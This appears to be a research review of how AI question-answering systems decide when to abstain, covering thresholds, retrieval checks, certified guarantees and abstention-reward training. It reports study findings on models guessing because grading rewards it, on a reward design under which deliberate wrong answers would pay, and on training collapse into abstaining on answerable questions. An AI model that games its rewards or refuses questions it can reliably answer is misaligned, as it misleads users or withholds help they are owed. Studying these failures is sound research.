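Adding examples of appropriate abstention to the prompt worked better. It raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. Limiting the number of searches may also help. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy after about seven searches, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable questions as the limit rose.

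### One threshold, different cut-offs

The threshold t depends on how bad errors and abstentions are, so poor retrieval is not in itself a reason to change it. If the estimated probability of being correct already takes the evidence into account, poor evidence lowers that probability and the assistant abstains more often at the same t. A raw confidence score needs different treatment because the same score can correspond to different probabilities of being correct in different retrieval conditions.

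Suppose answers with a score of 0.9 are correct 95% of the time when retrieval is good and 70% of the time when it is poor. If 70% of these answers come from good retrieval, the share that is correct is

$$0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.70=87.5\%$$

If the document collection then goes out of date and only 30% come from good retrieval, the share falls to 77.5%. With L = 4, t is 0.80, so the average answer is above the threshold before the change and below it afterwards:

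| Policy for answers with a score of 0.9 | Average value, 70% good retrieval | Average value, 30% good retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Release all of them | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Withhold all of them | 0 | 0 |
| Release only those with good retrieval | 0.525 | 0.225 |

An operator who still used a single cut-off set before the change would now be doing more harm than good. If the operator recalibrated on the new mix, they would find that these answers are 77.5% reliable and withhold them all. Distinguishing good retrieval from poor is better, because the assistant can keep giving the answers that are 95% reliable.

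Joren and colleagues' formula makes this distinction with a single threshold on p. Rearranged, it tells the assistant to answer when

$$s\ge\frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{t}{1-t}-a-c\,z\right)$$

If b and c are positive, sufficient text therefore lowers the required confidence score by c/b.

A real assistant can only estimate how good its retrieval was. Suppose a check classifies retrieval as good or poor with 90% accuracy, regardless of whether the answer is right. Among the answers it labels as having good retrieval, 93.9% are correct before the change and 89.9% after it. With L = 10, t is 0.909, so the operator could release these answers before the change but not after it. Separate cut-offs make the system less sensitive to the mix, but the operator still has to recalibrate when the mix changes.

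How well a model's confidence scores match its accuracy depends on the retrieved text. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration was worse when none of the ten retrieved passages was helpful. With one helpful passage, models tended to be underconfident on most types of question. No method of scoring confidence was best for every mix of passages.

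The search tool's own scores are also an unreliable guide to whether a search has succeeded. According to *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), popular software for building these systems lets developers discard passages whose similarity to the question is below a fixed cut-off. But the paper reports that on questions that required reasoning, the top passage's score had an AUROC of only 0.583 for telling successful searches from failed ones, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between scores did better, with an AUROC of 0.724.

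### Which remedy fits which fault

| Remedy | Most useful when | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | The text lacks a necessary fact | A false passage can pass |
| Cut-offs by retrieval condition | The same score means different things | Each condition needs its own labelled questions |
| Further search | Another document probably has the fact | It may return more misleading text |
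| Recalibration | The documents, search tool or model have changed | It needs new labelled questions each time |

A sufficiency check seems most useful as one input to the estimate of p. An assistant that always abstained when the check failed would withhold answers the model reliably gets right without retrieval, and if it always answered when the check passed, it would repeat errors from false passages. The check should also report what is missing, so the assistant can decide whether to search again or ask the user.

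Simple measures of retrieval quality can also inform the estimate. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) used logistic regression to combine a few features of the question and its search results, such as the question's length. At 50% coverage on Musique, this reduced the paper's measure of wrong answers from 39.5% to 20.6%. The method worked almost as well on datasets it wasn't fitted on, although the most informative feature varied between datasets.

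To certify a 1% error limit separately for good and poor retrieval, an operator needs at least 598 released answers without an error, twice as many as for a single cut-off. An operator with fewer labelled questions could certify only the answers with good retrieval and have the assistant abstain when retrieval is poor.

Another search is worthwhile only if it could improve the decision enough to justify the added delay and expense. *AB-RAG* (2026) uses one confidence estimate to choose between answering, searching again and abstaining. With a commercial model on TriviaQA, none of the 61 low-confidence answers matched the reference answer exactly, so these were good candidates for another search. But only 57.6% of the high-confidence answers matched exactly. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, but if 57.6% were the true accuracy, even the high-confidence answers would be worth giving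 only if L were below about 1.4.

When the problem is a false retrieved passage, the assistant should next search for an independent source, because ten pages that copied the same mistake are hardly better evidence than one. For a drug dose, it could compare the page with the manufacturer's current label and abstain if they differ.

### Guarantees for systems that retrieve

*TRAQ* (2023) applied conformal prediction to question answering with retrieved documents. *C-RAG* (2024) derived limits on the risk of error, including limits that hold under some changes in the distribution of questions.

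Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, address the decision about when to answer more directly. Their system has one cut-off for answers from memory and another for answers based on retrieval:

1. The model answers from memory, and the system releases the answer if its uncertainty score is low enough.
2. Otherwise the system retrieves documents, and the model answers again.
3. The system releases the second answer if its uncertainty is below the other cut-off, and abstains if not.

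The first cut-off determines which questions reach the second, so Jia and colleagues test the cut-offs in pairs. A pair qualifies if the Clopper-Pearson bound on its selective risk is at most α. BalanceRAG starts with one promising pair, chosen on separate questions, and gives it the whole permitted failure probability δ, because dividing δ equally among hundreds of pairs would make each test very strict. Each time a pair qualifies, its share of δ passes to neighbouring pairs that release more answers. The system uses the qualifying pair that released the most answers, whose selective risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

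In the reported tests on TriviaQA, with δ = 10%, the error rate exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of 100 random splits at every limit tried. The method often found usable cut-offs where setting them one at a time found none. However, the main tests counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.7 for similarity in meaning to the reference answer. "Every four hours" and "every six hours" might well pass as similar, so a drug-information service would need stricter grading.

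An accuracy guarantee for one document collection may not hold for another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a method that removes doubtful claims from answers. When the method was calibrated on claims from a different source than the test claims, accuracy could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Jia and colleagues also advise recalibrating when the questions, documents or model change.

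Frequent updates also make certification errors add up. If an operator updates the document index every week and certifies each version with an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, avoid this by dividing a single 5% chance of failure among all the updates. The operator has to choose the new version first and then collect new labelled questions to calibrate it. Every attempt uses up part of the 5%, even if the operator discards the result, so retrying until a version passes by luck doesn't raise the total chance of failure above 5%.

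In a test of the procedure, a weaker model replaced the original. The system returned sets of possible answers, and at most 10% of these sets were supposed to omit the correct one. After recalibration, 8.9% omitted it, compared with 15.4% when the threshold still came from the old model's scores. The theory also covers changes to the documents and the search tool, but only for systems that choose from a fixed list of answers.

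Dubey and Huo also monitor the system between updates and raise an alarm if it misses too many correct answers. In simulations, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and never in the 222 runs with a harmless change or none. Each question that counts towards the alarm needs a verified answer, so a medical service would have to pay experts to check a sample. The service could sensibly check questions about recently changed documents more often, alongside a random sample of the rest.

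## Do models abstain more when told that errors cost more?

Stating a threshold in the prompt works only if the model's decisions change with the stated threshold or penalty. In most tests so far, those decisions have barely changed, and the wording of the prompt has affected them more than the stakes have.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. In Chow's rule, this means the penalty for a wrong answer (L) and the confidence threshold for answering (t) are both 0.

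Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. Model A abstains on those 40 questions, and model B guesses and gets eight of them right:

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (L = 0) | 60 | 68 |
| L = 1 | 60 | 36 |
| L = 3 | 60 | −28 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank B first. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores best when a search finds nothing.

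Grading helps explain why errors persist, but they begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts in that text, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This limit applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

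The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each test question. For t = 0.9, the instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is the value of L for that threshold, although for t = 0.75 the paper prints 2 instead of 3. When a test leaves the penalty unstated, a cautious model will do best if the penalty is heavy and a bolder one if it is light. Stating it would mean a single model could adjust and do best at every level. Kalai and colleagues want this instruction in mainstream tests, because a few specialised ones wouldn't change which models top the leaderboards.

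"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering only when the model's chance of being correct exceeds a stated threshold. Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage. The paper leaves open whether existing models behave this way.

### Raising the penalty for errors

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for an error, so the confidence above which a model should answer ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems on which all ten models got most of their answers wrong.

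The abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The models' stated confidence rightly stayed the same, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. But the models didn't use that confidence to decide when to abstain.

Wang and colleagues then made the decision outside the model by withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below t. They measured the results by normalised utility, which is the average number of points per question divided by 1 + L. This is the same as

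$$\text{coverage}\times(\text{share of answers correct}-t)$$

Always abstaining scores 0. The table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Utility, model decides | Utility, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
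| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The external threshold helped all ten models, but every one would still have done better by always abstaining. GPT-5-mini's utility of −0.087 at a penalty of 10 would mean losing about one point per question. The models were overconfident, so many wrong answers passed the threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold withheld almost all its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a few models scored above zero with the external threshold, but none exceeded 0.007. Wang and colleagues used the models' stated confidence without correcting it. Correcting it on labelled questions first might have helped.

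The prompt may have contributed to the models' failure to abstain, because it also told them to provide their "best answer". Another version told them to abstain if their confidence was too low, which made almost no difference, but it also asked for a best answer. The tests on Humanity's Last Exam used 128 questions at each penalty, so they could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but following the rule would have required a much larger change.

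### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for errors. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer.

The table gives the threshold that Chow's rule implies for each set of points, along with what the model did:

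| Points for correct / wrong / abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on how often the model abstained, although it should have made the model far more cautious. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions. It should have answered none, because abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned only 1.

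In other tests, the model did abstain more when Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 0 to 1 point. It seems to have responded to whether there was a penalty but not to its size.

The full method, I-CALM, also asks for the model's confidence and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Using I-CALM with the 1 / −1 / 0.4 points, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of those wrong, so answering was worthwhile only if L was below 1.8. Selecting the same number of answers by highest stated confidence was slightly better, with 32.3% wrong. For Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, I-CALM did better than selecting by confidence (51.5% wrong against 57.1%).

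Zong and colleagues also tried telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. An operator who reuses such an instruction with a new model could therefore find that it abstains much more or less often than the old one.

### Abstaining often and following a threshold

An assistant that abstains on 90% of questions both when t is 0.9 and when t is 0.5 is ignoring the threshold, though it may seem to follow it if tested only at 0.9. If the threshold doesn't affect its estimates of its own accuracy, an assistant that follows the rule should never answer more questions as t rises, and should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

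Moon applied these checks to three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used a later version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In half of the tests, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA:

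| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Without the line, the models abstained less when the threshold was higher. On average, 13.5% of questions also failed the second check, compared with 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

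A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. The small models may have rated nearly all their answers as less than 50% likely to be correct, in which case they were following the rule, but with estimates that were much too low. When Moon recalibrated their P(True) scores, 46% of the answers passed a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those were correct.

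Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the threshold. With t fixed at 0.75, the same 12 versions abstained at these average rates:

| Wording | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| The rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 10% and 35% |
| The rule alone | 20% |
| The rule as points, with a penalty of 3 for errors | 24% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
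| The rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Moon gave the models the probability that their answers were correct, to test whether they had failed only because they couldn't estimate it. The prompt showed a model its own answer to one of 50 questions, stated a probability that it was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that follows the rule would give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires.

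Some larger models did better on this test. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, and Phi-4, also a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line. Being able to compare a given probability with a threshold was therefore not enough to make them abstain much more as t rose.

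### Moving the threshold outside the model

Moon compared the "I abstain" line with an external threshold on the recalibrated P(True) score. Utility here has the same scale as in Wang and colleagues' tests. The last column shows what the model would earn if it gave exactly the answers that were correct:

| t | Answered (correct), "I abstain" line | Answered (correct), external threshold | Utility, line | Utility, external | Utility, perfect choice |
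|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% (82%) | 46% (71%) | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% (84%) | 17% (82%) | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% (81%) | 4% (89%) | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

Each figure is an average over the 12 versions, so the utilities can't be calculated exactly from the other columns. The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it released more answers. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, neither was clearly better at picking correct answers. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, changing the grades of two or three replies per model would erase the external threshold's advantage.

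These results also depend on recalibrating the score with questions from the same two collections as the test. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the external threshold released 29% of answers and had a utility of −0.066. That implies only about 52% of the released answers were correct, below the 75% needed to break even. The "I abstain" line scored 0.005 on the same questions. When the score was recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict, releasing only 11% of answers at t = 0.75, but its utility was still positive, at 0.015.

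The cut-off fell in the wrong place because scores that correspond to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA correspond to lower accuracy on the more obscure questions in PopQA. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found a similar problem with Qwen3-14B. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, a separate selector trained and calibrated on TriviaQA did worse than always abstaining.

The external threshold needed enough labelled questions for calibration, even when the dataset did not change. With OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, it lost an average of 0.042 points per question when Moon calibrated it on 100 questions, but gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. Using the P(True) score without recalibration lost 0.887.

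### Training a model to use the stated threshold

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to answer only when its recalibrated score exceeded the threshold in the prompt. One version saw thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 during training, and the other saw 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They answered these shares of 1,000 test questions:

| Thresholds used in training | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
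| Two | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Four | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the opposite of what the rule requires. The version trained on four answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and 0.1% of questions failed the second check, compared with 14.6% for the other version. It also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training, but not at 0.75. Moon trained it only once, and on 50% more examples than the other version, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

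Both versions abstained less when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, each answering about 93% of the questions at t = 0.75. An operator who changed the style instructions of a model trained this way could therefore accidentally disable its abstention threshold.

Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. After training on two thresholds, the model averaged 0.088 points per question at t = 0.75, up from −0.054. This was also a single run, with 500 test questions.

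Moon instead tried training the models to give better confidence estimates, so that software could apply the threshold. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 gave "29%" for almost every answer, which is useless for choosing between answers. Qwen2.5-7B used 14 different percentages, and applying an external threshold to them scored 0.074 points per question at t = 0.75. Moon also cites Reinforced Hesitation, a method that trains a separate model for each penalty. These models beat an external threshold when penalties were high.

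### Why larger models may respond more

Four larger models did respond to a stated threshold. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, as Moon reports, Kalai and colleagues found that they abstained more as t rose. The questions came from SimpleQA, and the scores are average points per question, with a penalty of 3 for an error at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9:

| Model | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
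| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models scored lower at both thresholds than they would have by always abstaining. They still gave too many wrong answers, and the heavier penalty for errors at 0.9 outweighed the benefit of abstaining more often.

Size could explain why these models responded when Moon's didn't. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model was better at comparing a given probability with the threshold. But two models with 32 billion parameters still changed their abstention rates by less than five percentage points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and several of the models Wang and colleagues tested were smaller versions of leading ones, such as GPT-5-mini.

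The prompts also differed in wording. The *Nature* study's prompt stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues' prompt stated only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models abstained more at higher stated thresholds, but their original instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, and they had to try 20 paraphrases.

Differences in grading make the rates harder to compare. Moon's main grader was a language model that could count a vague reply as an abstention. A simpler program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions from three of the four model families when the prompt lacked the "I abstain" line. For one reasoning model, the two methods gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%. When the prompt included the line, neither method showed abstention rising with the threshold, so grading doesn't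 explain that result.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of wording, because Moon changed the wording while keeping the models, questions and threshold the same, and abstention ranged from 9% to 91%. The effect of model size is harder to judge because larger models also differ in how developers trained them. Testing the same leading models with both a stated threshold and a stated penalty would help separate the effects of wording and size.

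The newest model in these tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026, and later models may respond differently. An operator can check a later model by asking it the same labelled questions at several stated thresholds, using the exact prompt planned for users. The model should pass the two checks for following a threshold, and the share of its answers that are correct should exceed t at each threshold t.

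## Training models to abstain

Telling a model in the prompt that errors will be penalized usually has little effect on how often it answers, so researchers have tried building the penalty into training. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training question, a grader gives each one a reward, and the training program makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

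### How the rewards set a threshold

Ordinary training of this kind rewards only correct answers, so it encourages guessing just as accuracy-based tests do. Three-reward training gives abstention a reward of its own. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering is worth p − (1 − p) on average, and it beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{1+a}{2}$$

TruthRL sets a, the reward for abstaining, at 0, which makes the threshold 0.5. A model that maximized its expected reward would state a drug dose even if the dose had only a 51% chance of being correct. A developer who wants more caution can raise a, or keep it at 0 and increase the penalty for wrong answers. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer give a threshold of L/(1 + L), as in Chow's rule.

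### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, a method they call "Reinforced Hesitation". They had first tried prompts that set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of the 11 models they prompted this way, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions.

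They then trained a separate small model for each penalty. Qwen3-1.7B learned logic puzzles and multiple-choice medical questions, and Qwen3.5-4B learned competition mathematics. The table shows the share of questions answered and, in brackets, the share of those answers that were wrong:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% (11.4%) | 100% (49.9%) |
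| 1 | 0.50 | 93.9% (6.7%) | 53.8% (40.7%) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 91.8% (6.6%) | 21.1% (24.5%) |
| 5 | 0.83 | 87.0% (6.0%) | 7.3% (13.0%) |
| 10 | 0.91 | 65.6% (4.2%) | 0.4% (not reported) |

Higher penalties made the models more cautious, and more accurate when they did answer. The penalties also covered a wider range than those in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which Mohamadi and colleagues calculate went no higher than the equivalent of L = 1.86.

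At L = 10, the medical model abstained on almost everything. This was close to the best it could do, since even the L = 5 model got only 87% of its answers right and the threshold at L = 10 is 91%. The puzzle model trained at L = 20 also abstained on everything, but in that case the training had failed, since the puzzle model trained at L = 10 still scored 0.559 points per question with a 20-point penalty for errors, while always abstaining scores zero.

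Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the models abstained on the right questions by checking how the L = 0 model did on the questions the others declined. In mathematics, it solved 34% of the problems that the L = 1 model declined and 75% of those that the L = 10 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. The L = 10 model was still right to abstain, because a 75% chance of success is too low when a wrong answer loses ten points, but it gave up many correct answers.

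### One model for all penalties

A single model that adjusted to a stated penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a mathematics model on prompts that stated the penalty L, which they drew at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

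The averaging of rewards during training could explain this. If the model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is

$$P(\text{correct})-\bar{L}\,P(\text{wrong}),\qquad \bar{L}=\frac{0+1+2+5+10}{5}=3.6$$

which is what it would earn if the penalty were always 3.6. Training can therefore make most of its progress by finding one compromise level of caution. Learning how each stated number should change each decision is harder and adds less. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one told the penalty, which fits this explanation. Moon had some success in training one model on four stated thresholds, but used a recalibrated confidence score to determine the right decision at each one.

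### Rewards that depend on difficulty or evidence

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. The model writes eight responses, and the training program calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are correct. The reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p̂, so abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

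This doesn't make the threshold vary with difficulty. An attempt is worth 2p̂ − 1 and abstaining is worth 1 − 2p̂. These are equal only when p̂ is 0.5, so the break-even point is the same as for TruthRL. The new reward only doubles the difference in value between answering and abstaining.

Using this reward directly lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The training program compares each response with the group average, so a large reward for abstaining reduced the credit for rare correct answers to hard questions. TIAR avoids this by adjusting the credit for abstentions after the comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets from AbstentionBench, using an F1 score that counts both missed and needless abstentions. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on at least 17 datasets about 36% of the time. Pan and colleagues also trained each model only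 once, so the evidence that TIAR is better is weak.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward a model for judging whether retrieved passages contain enough evidence. The model must either quote the supporting sentences and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient. In the second case it can add a best guess, which earns nothing. The reward has three parts:

1. A response in the required format earns 0.5.
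2. A correct judgement about the evidence earns another 1. After a wrong judgement, the model earns nothing more.
3. If the evidence is sufficient and the model answers, it earns further credit for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference versions.

If the insufficient passages were all irrelevant, the model could learn to spot irrelevance instead of missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected sets of passages that several search tools had ranked highly. They made sure half of the sets contained the supporting passages. In the other half, they replaced the supporting passages with an equal number that didn't support the answer.

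They tested the method on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and on HotpotQA. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly when the evidence was sufficient, followed by the share on which the model correctly declared it insufficient:

| Model | QASPER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
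| ARENA-8B, which had no reward for abstaining | 69.2% / 0.4% | 87.8% / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B with TrustAlign, an earlier method | 36.8% / 61.0% | 11.5% / 96.6% |

GRACE had the best balance, but the model still answered a third of the HotpotQA questions that lacked evidence. One reason may be that GRACE doesn't deduct points for a wrong answer. Suppose a good answer earns 1 point for its content, and the evidence has a 40% chance of being sufficient. Answering then scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient scores only 0.6. Answering has the higher average score whenever the chance is above one third, so a high-stakes version would need a penalty for unsupported answers.

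### Collapse into always abstaining

A model can learn to abstain even on questions it can answer reliably. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty for errors. On 500 other easy questions, the median probability that the model would attempt an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. Yet when the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

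In a second set of runs without rewards for the hard questions, the probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had therefore taught the model to abstain on easy ones too. This can happen only if answering everything would lose points on average, meaning the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. At L = 9, even a model with 89% accuracy is at risk, so the danger is greatest at the penalties that high-stakes services need.

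A collapsed model recovers slowly because it produces few answers to learn from. The rewards affect its decision to answer in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is its probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when q is 0.0001. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that the same factor weakens this pull. In their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, recovery took more than 6,000 steps. Developers need to track coverage as well as the average reward, because the average reward rises towards zero during a collapse, which looks like progress.

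Excessive abstention also occurs because many training programs rescale rewards within each group of responses. GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and one abstention. Whether the abstention's reward is 0 or −0.9, rescaling turns it into +2 and each wrong answer's reward into −0.5. The two settings imply thresholds of 0.5 and 0.05, but in this group they encourage abstention equally.

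Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that groups containing only errors and abstentions were common early in training and pushed models into an "abstention trap". A test by Zhang and colleagues fits this account. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At −0.9 it answered far fewer, and raising the reward further to 0 made little difference.

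Rescaling can also cancel a heavy penalty. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's rescaled score is −2.65 whether the penalty L is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that once a model rarely answers, rescaling moves its confidence threshold for answering to 0.5, whatever penalty the developer chose.

Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is hard to predict from the rewards used in training. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Natural Questions dataset with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but Gao's model answered 17% of the test questions and Zhang's answered 51%.

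To avoid the trap, KARL rewards abstention only if every sampled answer to a question is wrong, and penalises it otherwise. It also begins by training partly on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B answered 59% of Natural Questions, compared with 46% under TruthRL's rewards, but 28% of its answers were wrong, compared with 25%. The rule seems too permissive for high-stakes use, because a model with a 20% chance of being correct will get at least one of eight sampled answers right 83% of the time, and KARL would then penalise it for abstaining.

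Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, and software applies the threshold later. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their experiments is

$$2y+1-(y-c)^2$$

Without the 2y bonus for correct answers, a model could earn more by giving wrong answers on purpose. On a question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt with a reported confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 would earn 1. The bonus raises the honest attempt's average to 1.39. Training with this reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a probe to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they didn't test whether the model could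 state it in words.

### Learning which questions look hard

Training can also teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question rather than on questions it can't answer. R-Tuning, an older method, fine-tunes a model on example answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the original model answered unreliably. Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B using Natural Questions, which asks for short free-form answers. The model then abstained on 88% of the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge, although it had answered 82% of them correctly before training.

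Mohamadi and colleagues' L = 1 medical model answered 54% of short recall questions but 76% of long case descriptions. The L = 0 model's accuracy was similar on both (50% and 53%), so the format probably affected whether the L = 1 model answered. The L = 10 model abstained on 69–78% of its attempts at three logic puzzles that the L = 0 model solved at least 98% of the time. The L = 10 model's written reasoning for abstaining often mentioned a lack of time or the puzzle's complexity.

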